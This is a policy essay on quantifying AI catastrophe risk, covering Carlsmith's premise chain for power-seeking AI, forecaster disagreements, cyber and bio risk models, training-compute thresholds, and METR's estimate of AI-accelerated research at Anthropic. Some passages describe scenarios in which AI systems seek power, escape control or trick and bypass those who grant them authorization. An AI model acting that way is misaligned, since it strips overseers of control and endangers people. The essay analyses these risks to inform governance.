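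Judgment did worse over longer periods. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 laypeople to forecast the rest of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). The experts' median forecast was 30,000 UK deaths by the end of December, and the laypeople's was 20,000. The actual number was 75,346. For each of four questions, participants also gave a range that they thought had a 75 percent chance of containing the answer. The experts' ranges contained an average of 1.8 of the four answers, while well-calibrated ranges would have contained about three.

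Recchia and colleagues didn't compare these forecasts with models, so their study can't show that a model would have done better. The results do fit Dawes's view of what experts are good at. The experts' median estimate of the British fatality rate was 9.5 deaths per 1,000 infections, fairly close to the later estimate of 11.8. They were much further off on total deaths, which also depended on how far the virus would spread.

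Expert judgment was also available sooner. McAndrew and Reich began surveying specialists in February 2020, when few modelling teams had published predictions (*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, 2022).

For forecasts a few weeks ahead, human judgment was about as good as the epidemic models, which weakens the claim that a written model will outperform the one in someone's head. The two are also hard to separate, since Bosse and colleagues let participants consult models, and modellers use judgment to build them. Everyone in these studies had to state a number and a range, so even forecasts made without equations could be checked. Someone who rejects a flawed model can therefore use stated judgments with a track record instead of relying on an unstated model.

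Models keep an advantage over human forecasters for predicting what a policy would do. A person who forecasts falling cases may already be counting on a lockdown, so the forecast can't help a minister decide whether to order one. Bosse and colleagues think it may be hard to get people to set such expectations aside, whereas a modeller can run the equations with and without the lockdown. However, these studies scored forecasts, not decisions, so they don't answer Pindyck's worry that officials will trust a bad number more when it comes from a computer.

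### What carries over to AI

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that policymakers borrow from climate policy and public health, because AI systems increasingly show the same feedback loops, cascading effects and rare extreme outcomes. But modellers in both fields had advantages that AI modellers lack.

Climate scientists could base much of their work on tested physics, and epidemiologists knew that the virus needed contact between people to spread. No comparable theory connects an AI system's size or test scores to the harm it might do. Scaling laws, the best-known regularities in AI, are curves fitted to data. They describe how a system's prediction errors shrink as developers use more training compute, but they don't cover harm.

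There is also no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how often they happen. Scientists can sometimes calculate a risk without such a record. Thompson and Smith mention that scientists once calculated whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, using what they knew about nuclear reactions and how hot gas loses energy. Someone who models an AI catastrophe has neither past cases nor established laws, so a change of equations is likely to matter more than it did in the climate and pandemic models, and data will be less help in ruling out the wrong ones.

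Access to data is another difference. Nordhaus's critics could run DICE themselves, and COVID-19 modellers used death counts that governments published. AI companies hold much of the equivalent data, such as how much AI speeds up their own research and how often their systems misbehave in internal use. Outsiders may be able to rerun a model's equations but not check its inputs. Jackson, Raman and Kryś (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that regulatory proposals increasingly require assessments of systemic risk, although rigorous quantitative methods for these assessments don't yet exist. They think progress will depend partly on independent evaluation and on tiered disclosure, which gives some reviewers more information than the public gets.

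Many people who model AI have a stake in the results. Some work for companies that sell AI and others for organizations that exist to reduce its dangers, so bias could run in either direction. Pindyck criticized climate models for giving modellers too much freedom to choose inputs, and AI modellers have even more freedom because they have less data to constrain them. Publicity may make this worse. Recchia and colleagues cite research in which geopolitical experts who had more contact with policymakers and the media tended to be more overconfident.

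But AI forecasters have one advantage over climate economists. Developers release new systems every few months and testers score them on benchmarks, so forecasters can regularly check their predictions of the next year's scores against results. Regular feedback can help people learn how much to trust their own forecasts, and Recchia and colleagues note that weather forecasters, who get it constantly, seem to be particularly well calibrated.

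A good record of forecasting benchmark scores would support the part of a risk model that deals with how fast AI improves. But whether a more capable system would cause a catastrophe also depends on what it tries to do, how people use it and whether safeguards work, and accurate forecasts of scores provide little evidence about these.

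## Can a model give a usable probability of AI catastrophe?

The best-known estimate of the risk from AI comes from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The paper examines one scenario, in which people build AI systems that make plans and understand how to gain power, some of these systems pursue aims that nobody intended, and humanity permanently loses control by 2070. Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, split this scenario into six premises, guessed the probability of each, and multiplied the six numbers together.

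| Premise | Probability if the premises above it are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
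| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Losing power this way is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5.1% |

The arithmetic relies on conditional probability, the chance of one thing given that another has happened:

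P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The 40 percent for the fifth premise is the chance that humanity loses power if AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith thought things would look dire by then, though a trillion dollars is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, and people might still get the problem under control.

Small changes to the premises' probabilities change their product a lot. Adding ten percentage points to each (and capping the last at 100) raises the product to about 13 percent, while subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 1.6 percent. It would be hard to argue that the third premise deserves 40 percent rather than 30 or 50, yet moving all six premises across a range that wide changes the total by a factor of eight. When Carlsmith tried low and high values, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and the central estimate itself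 varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on mood.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that the estimate had risen to more than 10 percent. The note gives no new values for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones changed.

### Do long chains push the answer down?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the risk at 77 percent or more in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He used a shorter version of the argument with three premises, to which he assigned probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent. Carlsmith had assigned them 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again multiply to about 5 percent.

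Most of that gap comes from disagreement about AI, but Soares also blamed the method. People are reluctant to give any premise a probability close to 100 percent, so every extra premise lowers the final probability. Someone who gives every premise 50 percent gets 12.5 percent with three premises and 1.6 percent with six. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

People may also forget to condition each premise's probability on the earlier premises. Suppose governments and AI companies are equally likely to turn out competent or incompetent, and each of three safety failures has a 10 percent chance of happening if they are competent and a 90 percent chance if they are not. Each failure then has a 50 percent chance overall, and multiplying those chances gives 12.5 percent for all three. The correct answer is 36.5 percent, because the first failure is strong evidence of incompetence, which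 makes the other two much more likely.

Carlsmith had warned about both problems, but replied that some outcomes do require many things to happen. The chance that someone wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark is low, and multiplying probabilities to estimate it isn't a fallacy. He also thought three premises were too few to count as padding. But his shorter version is weak evidence that the number of premises doesn't matter, because he deliberately kept his probabilities consistent across versions.

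Catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true, for instance if someone built a dangerous system out of curiosity rather than for profit. Carlsmith therefore called the product of their probabilities a lower bound and suggested adding a percentage point or two. But it is a lower bound only if the six probabilities are right, and they could all be too high.

Some reviewers thought the argument neglected routes to safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner expected people to correct most failures with help from other AI systems, better security and control over computing hardware. Ben Levinstein wanted more attention to the balance of power between AI systems that behave as intended and those that don't. In principle, the 40 percent for the fifth premise already accounts for these possibilities, but a reader following a story toward disaster can easily overlook ways to prevent it. Eli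 Lifland, a forecaster, worried that the argument could also make the risk seem too low. Lasting safety requires that no developer anywhere releases a system that doesn't behave as intended, and someone who imagines one particular system escaping may underestimate how hard that is.

### Finding the premise in dispute

Open Philanthropy asked outside experts to review the argument, and *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* collects their responses. Their overall estimates run from 0.00002 percent, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to Soares's 77 percent. The highest is nearly four million times the lowest, which makes the range useless as a measurement of risk. The estimates for individual premises are more informative. The table compares Carlsmith's with those of Ben Garfinkel (one of the more sceptical reviewers), Daniel Kokotajlo (one of the most worried) and a panel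 of superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests).

| Premise | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible and affordable | 65% | 30% | 77% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Safe versions much harder | 40% | 15% | 75% | 58% |
| Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 50% | 90% | 25% |
| Permanent loss of power | 40% | 30% | 95% | 5% |
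| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 98% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.4% | 44% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate they gave | 5% | 0.4% | 65% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises a combined probability of 42 percent, against Carlsmith's 21. Their lower total comes entirely from the last three, to which they gave a combined probability of 0.5 percent, against Carlsmith's 25. Better evidence that safe systems are hard to build would therefore do little to settle the dispute. They disagree mainly about whether people would contain the damage, and partly about how bad losing power to AI would be, which is an ethical question.

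The first two premises can't explain the large differences either. AI has advanced quickly since 2021, but even if Carlsmith became certain of both, his total would rise only to 10 percent.

The superforecasters' overall estimate was five times the product of their answers. Soares's critique may explain some of the gap, but the product of a group's median answers also doesn't have to equal the group's median overall estimate.

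### What happened when forecasters argued about it

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether argument could bring such estimates closer together. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants (89 superforecasters and 80 experts). Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. The organizers paid people for persuading others. They could not reward anyone for correctly predicting human extinction, so they also rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

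The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25 to 12 percent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 percent, and three-quarters of them answered 1 percent or less. Few participants changed their minds. One participant later complained that their subgroup had hardly argued, so the lack of change may partly reflect low effort.

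The two groups gave different probabilities, but both ranked AI as a priority for extra resources. The superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate when asked to assume that AI with broadly human-level abilities would arrive by 2070.

A follow-up study brought together a "concerned" group (median estimate 25 percent) and a "sceptical" group (median 0.1 percent). *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026) reports that sceptics expected sweeping changes to come slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while the concerned group gave such arguments more weight. These differences go well beyond AI, which helps explain why months of discussion about AI didn't resolve them.

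Averaging can't resolve a gap this wide, because the result depends heavily on the method. The ordinary average of 25 and 0.1 percent is 12.6 percent, but the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 1.6 percent. Bates similarly argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that when the uncertainty in each premise of a chain spans orders of magnitude, a few high-risk possibilities dominate the average. Bates's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was 1.6 percent, and Bates thought the true risk was more likely than not below 3 percent. But someone deciding how much to spend on prevention can't ignore the unlikely high values. If each group has an even chance of being right, the probability to use is the ordinary average, 12.6 percent.

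Newer surveys haven't narrowed the range. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median was 5 percent, the mean was 16 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models the same question. Their median was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ran only from 3.5 to 15.8 percent.

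Kauk thinks the chatbots are probably repeating what people have written, including published polls, and 18 percent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Because the chatbots aren't independent, Levins's method of trusting what several models agree on fails here. A minister who consulted several chatbots might mistake their similar answers for a consensus.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

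The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all such estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic, and argue that none works for AI extinction.

Forecasters can support a probability by pointing to similar past events or by calculating it from a tested theory, but AI modellers have neither. People have compared extinction caused by AI to animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither comparison shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that a trend in deaths caused by AI so far wouldn't help, because it would describe current systems rather than the future ones people worry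 about.

Scientists can use physics and records of thousands of small impacts to estimate how often a civilization-ending asteroid hits Earth, but AI risk depends on technology and politics.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record can't show whether they exaggerate rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster is better on one standard score, and a trillion on another.

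Hardly any of the imagined events in this example are rare, so it proves less than it seems to. A tester could instead pick 500 events that almost never happen. The second forecaster would expect about five of them to occur, and if none did, the exaggeration would be obvious. So forecasters can build a record on rare events. The harder problem, which Narayanan and Kapoor raise first, is that skill at predicting other rare events may not carry over to predicting human extinction from AI.

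They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Carlsmith acknowledged a similar problem, since the people he talked to most about AI risk were friends and colleagues who were unusually worried about it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's deeper objection is about legitimacy. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that a forecaster's hunch isn't such a reason. Stating the hunch as a percentage can hide that it is a hunch. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), for example, uses rough guesses at the probabilities of catastrophe in its growth model. The guesses are based on experts' public estimates, taken from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. The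 paper calls the numbers guesses and makes no predictions from them, but people who later quote the results may be less careful.

### Deciding without a reliable number

Governments still have to decide what to do, and waiting is also a decision. Carlsmith argues that people's actions often amount to "bets" about the future even when nobody writes down a forecast. The reservoir council faced the same problem, and it could act without knowing the probability because it knew the break-even point. If p is the chance of catastrophe, r the share of that risk a safeguard removes, L the loss and c the cost, the safeguard is worth buying when

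p × r × L > c

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, and a safeguard would remove a tenth of the risk. (Both figures are invented, and extinction would be far worse.) If the safeguard costs $10 billion, it is worth buying when p, the probability of catastrophe, is above 0.1 percent, and both medians from the tournament are higher. If it costs $1 trillion, p has to be above 10 percent, so the decision depends on whether the concerned group is right.

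A government that refuses the $10 billion safeguard is acting as if the risk were below 0.1 percent, or the safeguard didn't work. An official therefore can't avoid the question by declining to name a probability, though this doesn't make an estimate of 3 percent any more reliable. A reader of the essay pointed out that uncertain estimates can be too low as well as too high. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict others. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a claim about how likely extinction is under different policies.

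The formula also shows that a policymaker needs more than the headline number, p. They also need to know r, how much a policy would change the risk, which is at least as hard to estimate. Another reader used asteroids to show that a policy can matter even when the estimated risk is low. If astronomers were sure that people would deflect any dangerous asteroid, they would put the chance of extinction near zero, but cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would be a mistake. Estimates of AI risk likewise include guesses about how hard people will try to prevent it, and forecasters rarely say what they assumed.

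Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would also ask experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The two answers may add up to less than 100 percent, and the remainder is ignorance. An expert who says 25 percent might be 25 percent certain of catastrophe and 75 percent certain of safety. Another who says 25 percent might have almost no evidence either way, but three times as much for safety as for catastrophe. A single probability makes these experts look the same, although new research is much more likely to change the second one's mind.

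The questions are more useful than the calculations based on the answers. Suppose one expert is 15 percent certain of catastrophe and 85 percent certain of safety, while another is 20 percent certain of catastrophe and 80 percent certain of safety. One standard rule for combining their answers gives a probability of catastrophe of at most 4 percent, and another gives at most 32 percent. Lohn acknowledges that the methods can give strange and varied results.

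### Models of one harm at a time

Some researchers have turned to narrower questions that they can partly answer with data. In a 2025 pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, the French non-profit SaferAI showed experts how AI models had done on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and asked them to estimate probabilities for steps in a cyberattack.

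Barrett, Murray and colleagues expanded this into nine models of different attacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Each model has roughly the form

expected harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The team broke the attacks into steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it. Experts then estimated how an AI system with a given benchmark score would change each factor, using the Delphi method, in which they see one another's answers and revise their own. The team combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation and found that AI made attacks more effective, faster and able to reach more targets.

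Estimates for narrower questions can still be very uncertain. If experts know each of the four factors to within a factor of three either way, and their errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of nine, so an estimate of $100 million would have a range of about $11 million to $900 million. If all four were off by a factor of three in the same direction, the product would be off by a factor of 81. But people can check each factor separately. Security companies count attacks, insurers record losses, and testers can measure how often an AI system gets through a defence.

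Barrett and colleagues also used AI models as simulated experts, which are cheaper than human ones. But in Kauk's results, the human researchers' answers on extinction risk varied five times as much as the AI models' did, so an interval built from simulated experts could be much too narrow.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a similar approach for biology in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). It asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent if an AI model could match a team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, and fell back to about 0.4 percent if governments also required checks on synthetic DNA orders and developers protected their models against misuse.

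Most of the experts expected AI to take years to reach that score, but testing showed that a model had already reached it by the time the study came out. Because the forecast was conditional, readers could go straight to the 1.5 percent estimate. That estimate is still a judgment, and no one has a record of forecasting such epidemics. But people could measure the test score before deciding what to do, which they can't do for most of Carlsmith's premises.

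### What the EU asks developers to do

The European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to write scenarios for each systemic risk, model how the harm could come about using methods that are at least state of the art, and estimate its probability and severity. The risks they must cover include cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI. Signing is voluntary, but gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

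The Code lets developers express their estimates of the probability of catastrophe as a distribution, a range, or a category such as "moderate", rather than requiring a single number. This flexibility is sensible while rigorous methods are missing, but it also allows a company to meet the duty with a label even if outsiders can't easily check how the company chose it. A stepwise model with published inputs would be easier to challenge.

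### Comparing safeguards when the total is unknown

A chain of premises can help to rank safeguards even if nobody trusts the overall probability it produces. Suppose one measure would cut the probability of Carlsmith's fifth premise by a quarter, and another would cut that of the fourth by a tenth. The first would reduce the overall probability by 25 percent and the second by 10 percent, whether it starts at 0.2 percent or 44 percent, because the other premises cancel out of the comparison. Dawes found that crude models often rank cases well, which is some encouragement, but nobody has outcomes against which to test a ranking of AI safeguards.

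The ranking can fail if a measure affects several premises at once. For example, a safeguard that prevents small accidents might also remove the warnings that would have led governments to act. Estimating the cuts also takes judgment, but it is easier for engineers to test whether a monitoring system catches misbehaving AI than for anyone to test whether humanity has a 5 percent chance of losing control by 2070.

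*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) uses a chain this way but gives no overall probability. It lists six conditions that would together be enough for a superintelligent system to cause a catastrophe within weeks, so that people can say which one they doubt. Luuk also simulated agents that search for useful discoveries, then added points where they had to wait for authorization. In a purely digital setting, these waits cut a highly intelligent agent's speed advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The size of this reduction depends on the assumption that intelligence can't shorten the wait. An agent that could trick or bypass whoever grants permission would keep more of its advantage, so a government choosing this safeguard should first test how easily AI systems can get around it.

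Researchers can also use the premises to organize their work. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises, so readers can see what evidence supports each one. A funder who accepts the superforecasters' answers would spend less on showing that AI systems can be misaligned and more on finding out whether people could stop a misaligned system once it had started doing damage.

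## Should a measured number such as training compute trigger regulation?

Governments have to choose which AI models to examine before people agree on how likely a catastrophe is. The EU, California and New York all start with training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Their rules rely on a simple model in which more compute makes an AI system more capable and a more capable system can do more damage, so risk rises with compute. Scaling laws support the link from compute to capability, but not the link from capability to harm.

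### How to estimate training compute

For most language models, a good estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of weights (the adjustable numbers inside an AI model, which developers call parameters) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. For each token, the computer multiplies by every weight and adds up the results, which takes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

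Meta trained Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens. That comes to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's main threshold of 10^25. Meta's largest model of 2024 had 405 billion weights and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold.

Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and only that fraction counts toward training compute. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold.

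An Nvidia H100 chip does around 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in a well-run training job, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the run costs about $14 million. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California and New York, would cost about $140 million.

### What happens to a developer who crosses the line

| Rule | Threshold | Other conditions | Duties above the threshold |
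|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP | The model can generate text, speech, images or video | Document the model, summarize its training data, adopt a copyright policy |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | None, but the developer can contest the label | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
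| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Fuller duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a report with each new model and report critical incidents within 15 days. Large companies must also publish a safety framework and follow it |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours |

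The 10^23 line comes from guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 and is only an indication. The 10^25 line is in the Act itself and creates a presumption of systemic risk, which a developer can rebut by arguing that its model poses none. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, but it then has to make the case itself, for instance by showing that the model has many business users.

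Under the guidelines, developers also count the compute used for later fine-tuning and for generating any synthetic training data, and their estimate should be accurate to within 30 percent. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

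None of these laws forbids a company to train or release a model just because it exceeds the compute threshold. But a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would bar developers from releasing models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP unless they took part in a federal testing programme.

A crude measure such as training compute is easier to defend when it triggers a reporting requirement than when it triggers a duty to be able to shut models down. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations, partly because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. The bill would have required developers to have that shutdown ability and let the state sue them over serious harm. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold but mostly requires disclosure.

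These thresholds can also change for political reasons. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and that December he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the fullest case for using training compute as a trigger in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Training compute rises with capability, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. Outsiders can check the figure against records of chips and cloud use. A developer that cuts compute to stay under the threshold usually gets a weaker model, which discourages evasion. Benchmark scores come closer to measuring danger, but they are available only after training, and a developer could deliberately make its model score low.

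Heim and Koessler want regulators to use training compute to identify models that deserve a closer look. Regulators would then require tests, and the results, not compute, would determine which safeguards the developer needs. Dawes's evidence supports this modest use of a crude score. A false alarm would lead to some testing and paperwork, which a company that has just spent $14 million on chips can probably afford.

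### What compute leaves out

Sara Hooker, who then ran the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a large 2023 model that Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed the following year. By the formula above, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and training Llama took 7.2 × 10^23, less than a fifth as much.

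Better algorithms and data explain much of this. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today takes 10^24 in a little over two years:

8 months × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months

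The range for the halving time gives 17 to 47 months. The rate may also differ by model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, traces most of the gains to changes that help large models more than small ones. If so, small models below the threshold are catching up more slowly than the eight-month figure implies.

A regulator can't fix the problem just by updating the threshold, because its two purposes require opposite changes. The threshold would have to fall by a factor of about 2.8 each year to keep covering models with a given dangerous ability. But to single out only the few most advanced models, it would have to rise as fast as the largest training runs, which Epoch AI has estimated grow by a factor of four to five each year. A fixed threshold gradually fails at both, covering more models that aren't among the most advanced and missing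 more that have the dangerous ability.

The best reply to this objection is that a threshold covering only the models of the developers with the most compute still gives society a warning, and some time to prepare before cheaper models catch up. Those developers benefit from better algorithms too, so they will usually reach a dangerous ability first, as Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown pointed out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). How useful the warning is depends on how long cheaper models take to catch up.

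Evidence from 2025 suggests that a model below a compute threshold can soon match a leading one. In January, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which was built on V3 and was well under the EU's threshold, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and coding. OpenAI had released the first version of o1 only four months earlier. Even within one company, more training compute did not always mean a better model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year and was less capable.

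Distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's answers, weakens the link between training compute and capability. DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 such answers, and one with 32 billion weights beat OpenAI's o1-mini on a range of tests. The EU's rule about synthetic data hardly affects this, because even if each answer ran to 10,000 tokens, generating them all would have taken about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, but a distillation as cheap as DeepSeek's would probably have fallen below that limit.

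### Gains after training

A model can also become more capable after its developer has stopped counting training compute. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls these improvements "non-model gains" and divides them into three kinds.

A model often does better when it reasons for longer at run time, and training compute doesn't include that extra reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Another technique brought a model with only 4 billion weights level with OpenAI's o3-mini. This matters for the argument about warning time because extra reasoning lets people with a freely downloadable model close some of the gap with the best private models.

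Tools and supporting software are another source. Google DeepMind gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and the resulting system, Big Sleep, found a previously unknown software vulnerability. Once someone publishes a method like this, anyone can copy it. The last source is assets that few people have, such as classified data or government expertise. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialized data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have.

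What people can do with a model depends on their money, skill and access as well as its training compute, so compute gives only a starting point. Goemans and colleagues would have testers estimate what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, because the most it can do is increasingly hard to determine. They would also regulate the companies, cloud services and AI agents involved. They would keep rules for individual models, and they acknowledge that some of the alternatives may be legally or technically impossible.

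### How many models will cross

Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP (90 percent ranges). They expected the number of models added to rise each year.

A relative threshold would keep the number of models covered each year steady. Kumar and Manning expected a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far to catch about 14 to 16 models a year. This would suit an agency that can only inspect a dozen or so models properly. But a model dangerous enough to inspect in 2026 would drop out of coverage by 2028 because other companies had trained bigger ones, even though it was no safer than before.

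Combining a fixed threshold that triggers light duties with a relative threshold that triggers heavier ones would avoid the worst problems of using either alone. The European Commission can already change its threshold without new legislation, and California's SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027.

### A trigger closer to the danger

Regulators could instead try to measure the development they fear, such as AI speeding up AI research so much that new dangers arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains a threshold for this. It has been in its current form since July 2026.

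Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have AI models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress in AI capabilities at twice both the rate it would have expected without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring even greater acceleration.

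"Twice the rate" means two years of progress in one. Progress in AI multiplies, so doubling the rate squares the yearly multiplier. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, which makes a ninefold gain. Progress at twice that rate would be a gain of 81-fold:

log 81 / log 9 = 2

The choice of baseline matters here. The 2024 version of the policy, which *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes, compared progress with the average between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated at the time that this average was about 35-fold a year, so doubling the pace would have required a gain of more than a thousandfold in one year.

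Crossing this threshold has milder consequences than crossing the EU's. Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, keep detailed logs of its AI development and have other AI systems search them for threats, test its models' behaviour systematically, and publish reports with outside review. These plans don't require it to stop training. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them alone.

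### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

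Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, meaning those whose answers someone can grade. The team said that a figure near 1.3 or near 3 times wouldn't have been surprising. AP (2026) summed up the finding as development at around twice the pace of a year earlier, and didn't mention the range or the kind of task.

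The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. An analyst plots these numbers against time, fits one straight line to those from before October 2025 and another to those from after, and divides the second slope by the first. METR's central estimate of this ratio is 1.9, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

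| What goes into the estimate | Speed-up | Is it at least 2? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main fit | 1.9 | Just short |
| 95 percent interval around the main fit | 1.5 to 2.8 | Could be either |
| An earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | about 1.7 | No |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 | Depends on the analysis |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | No |
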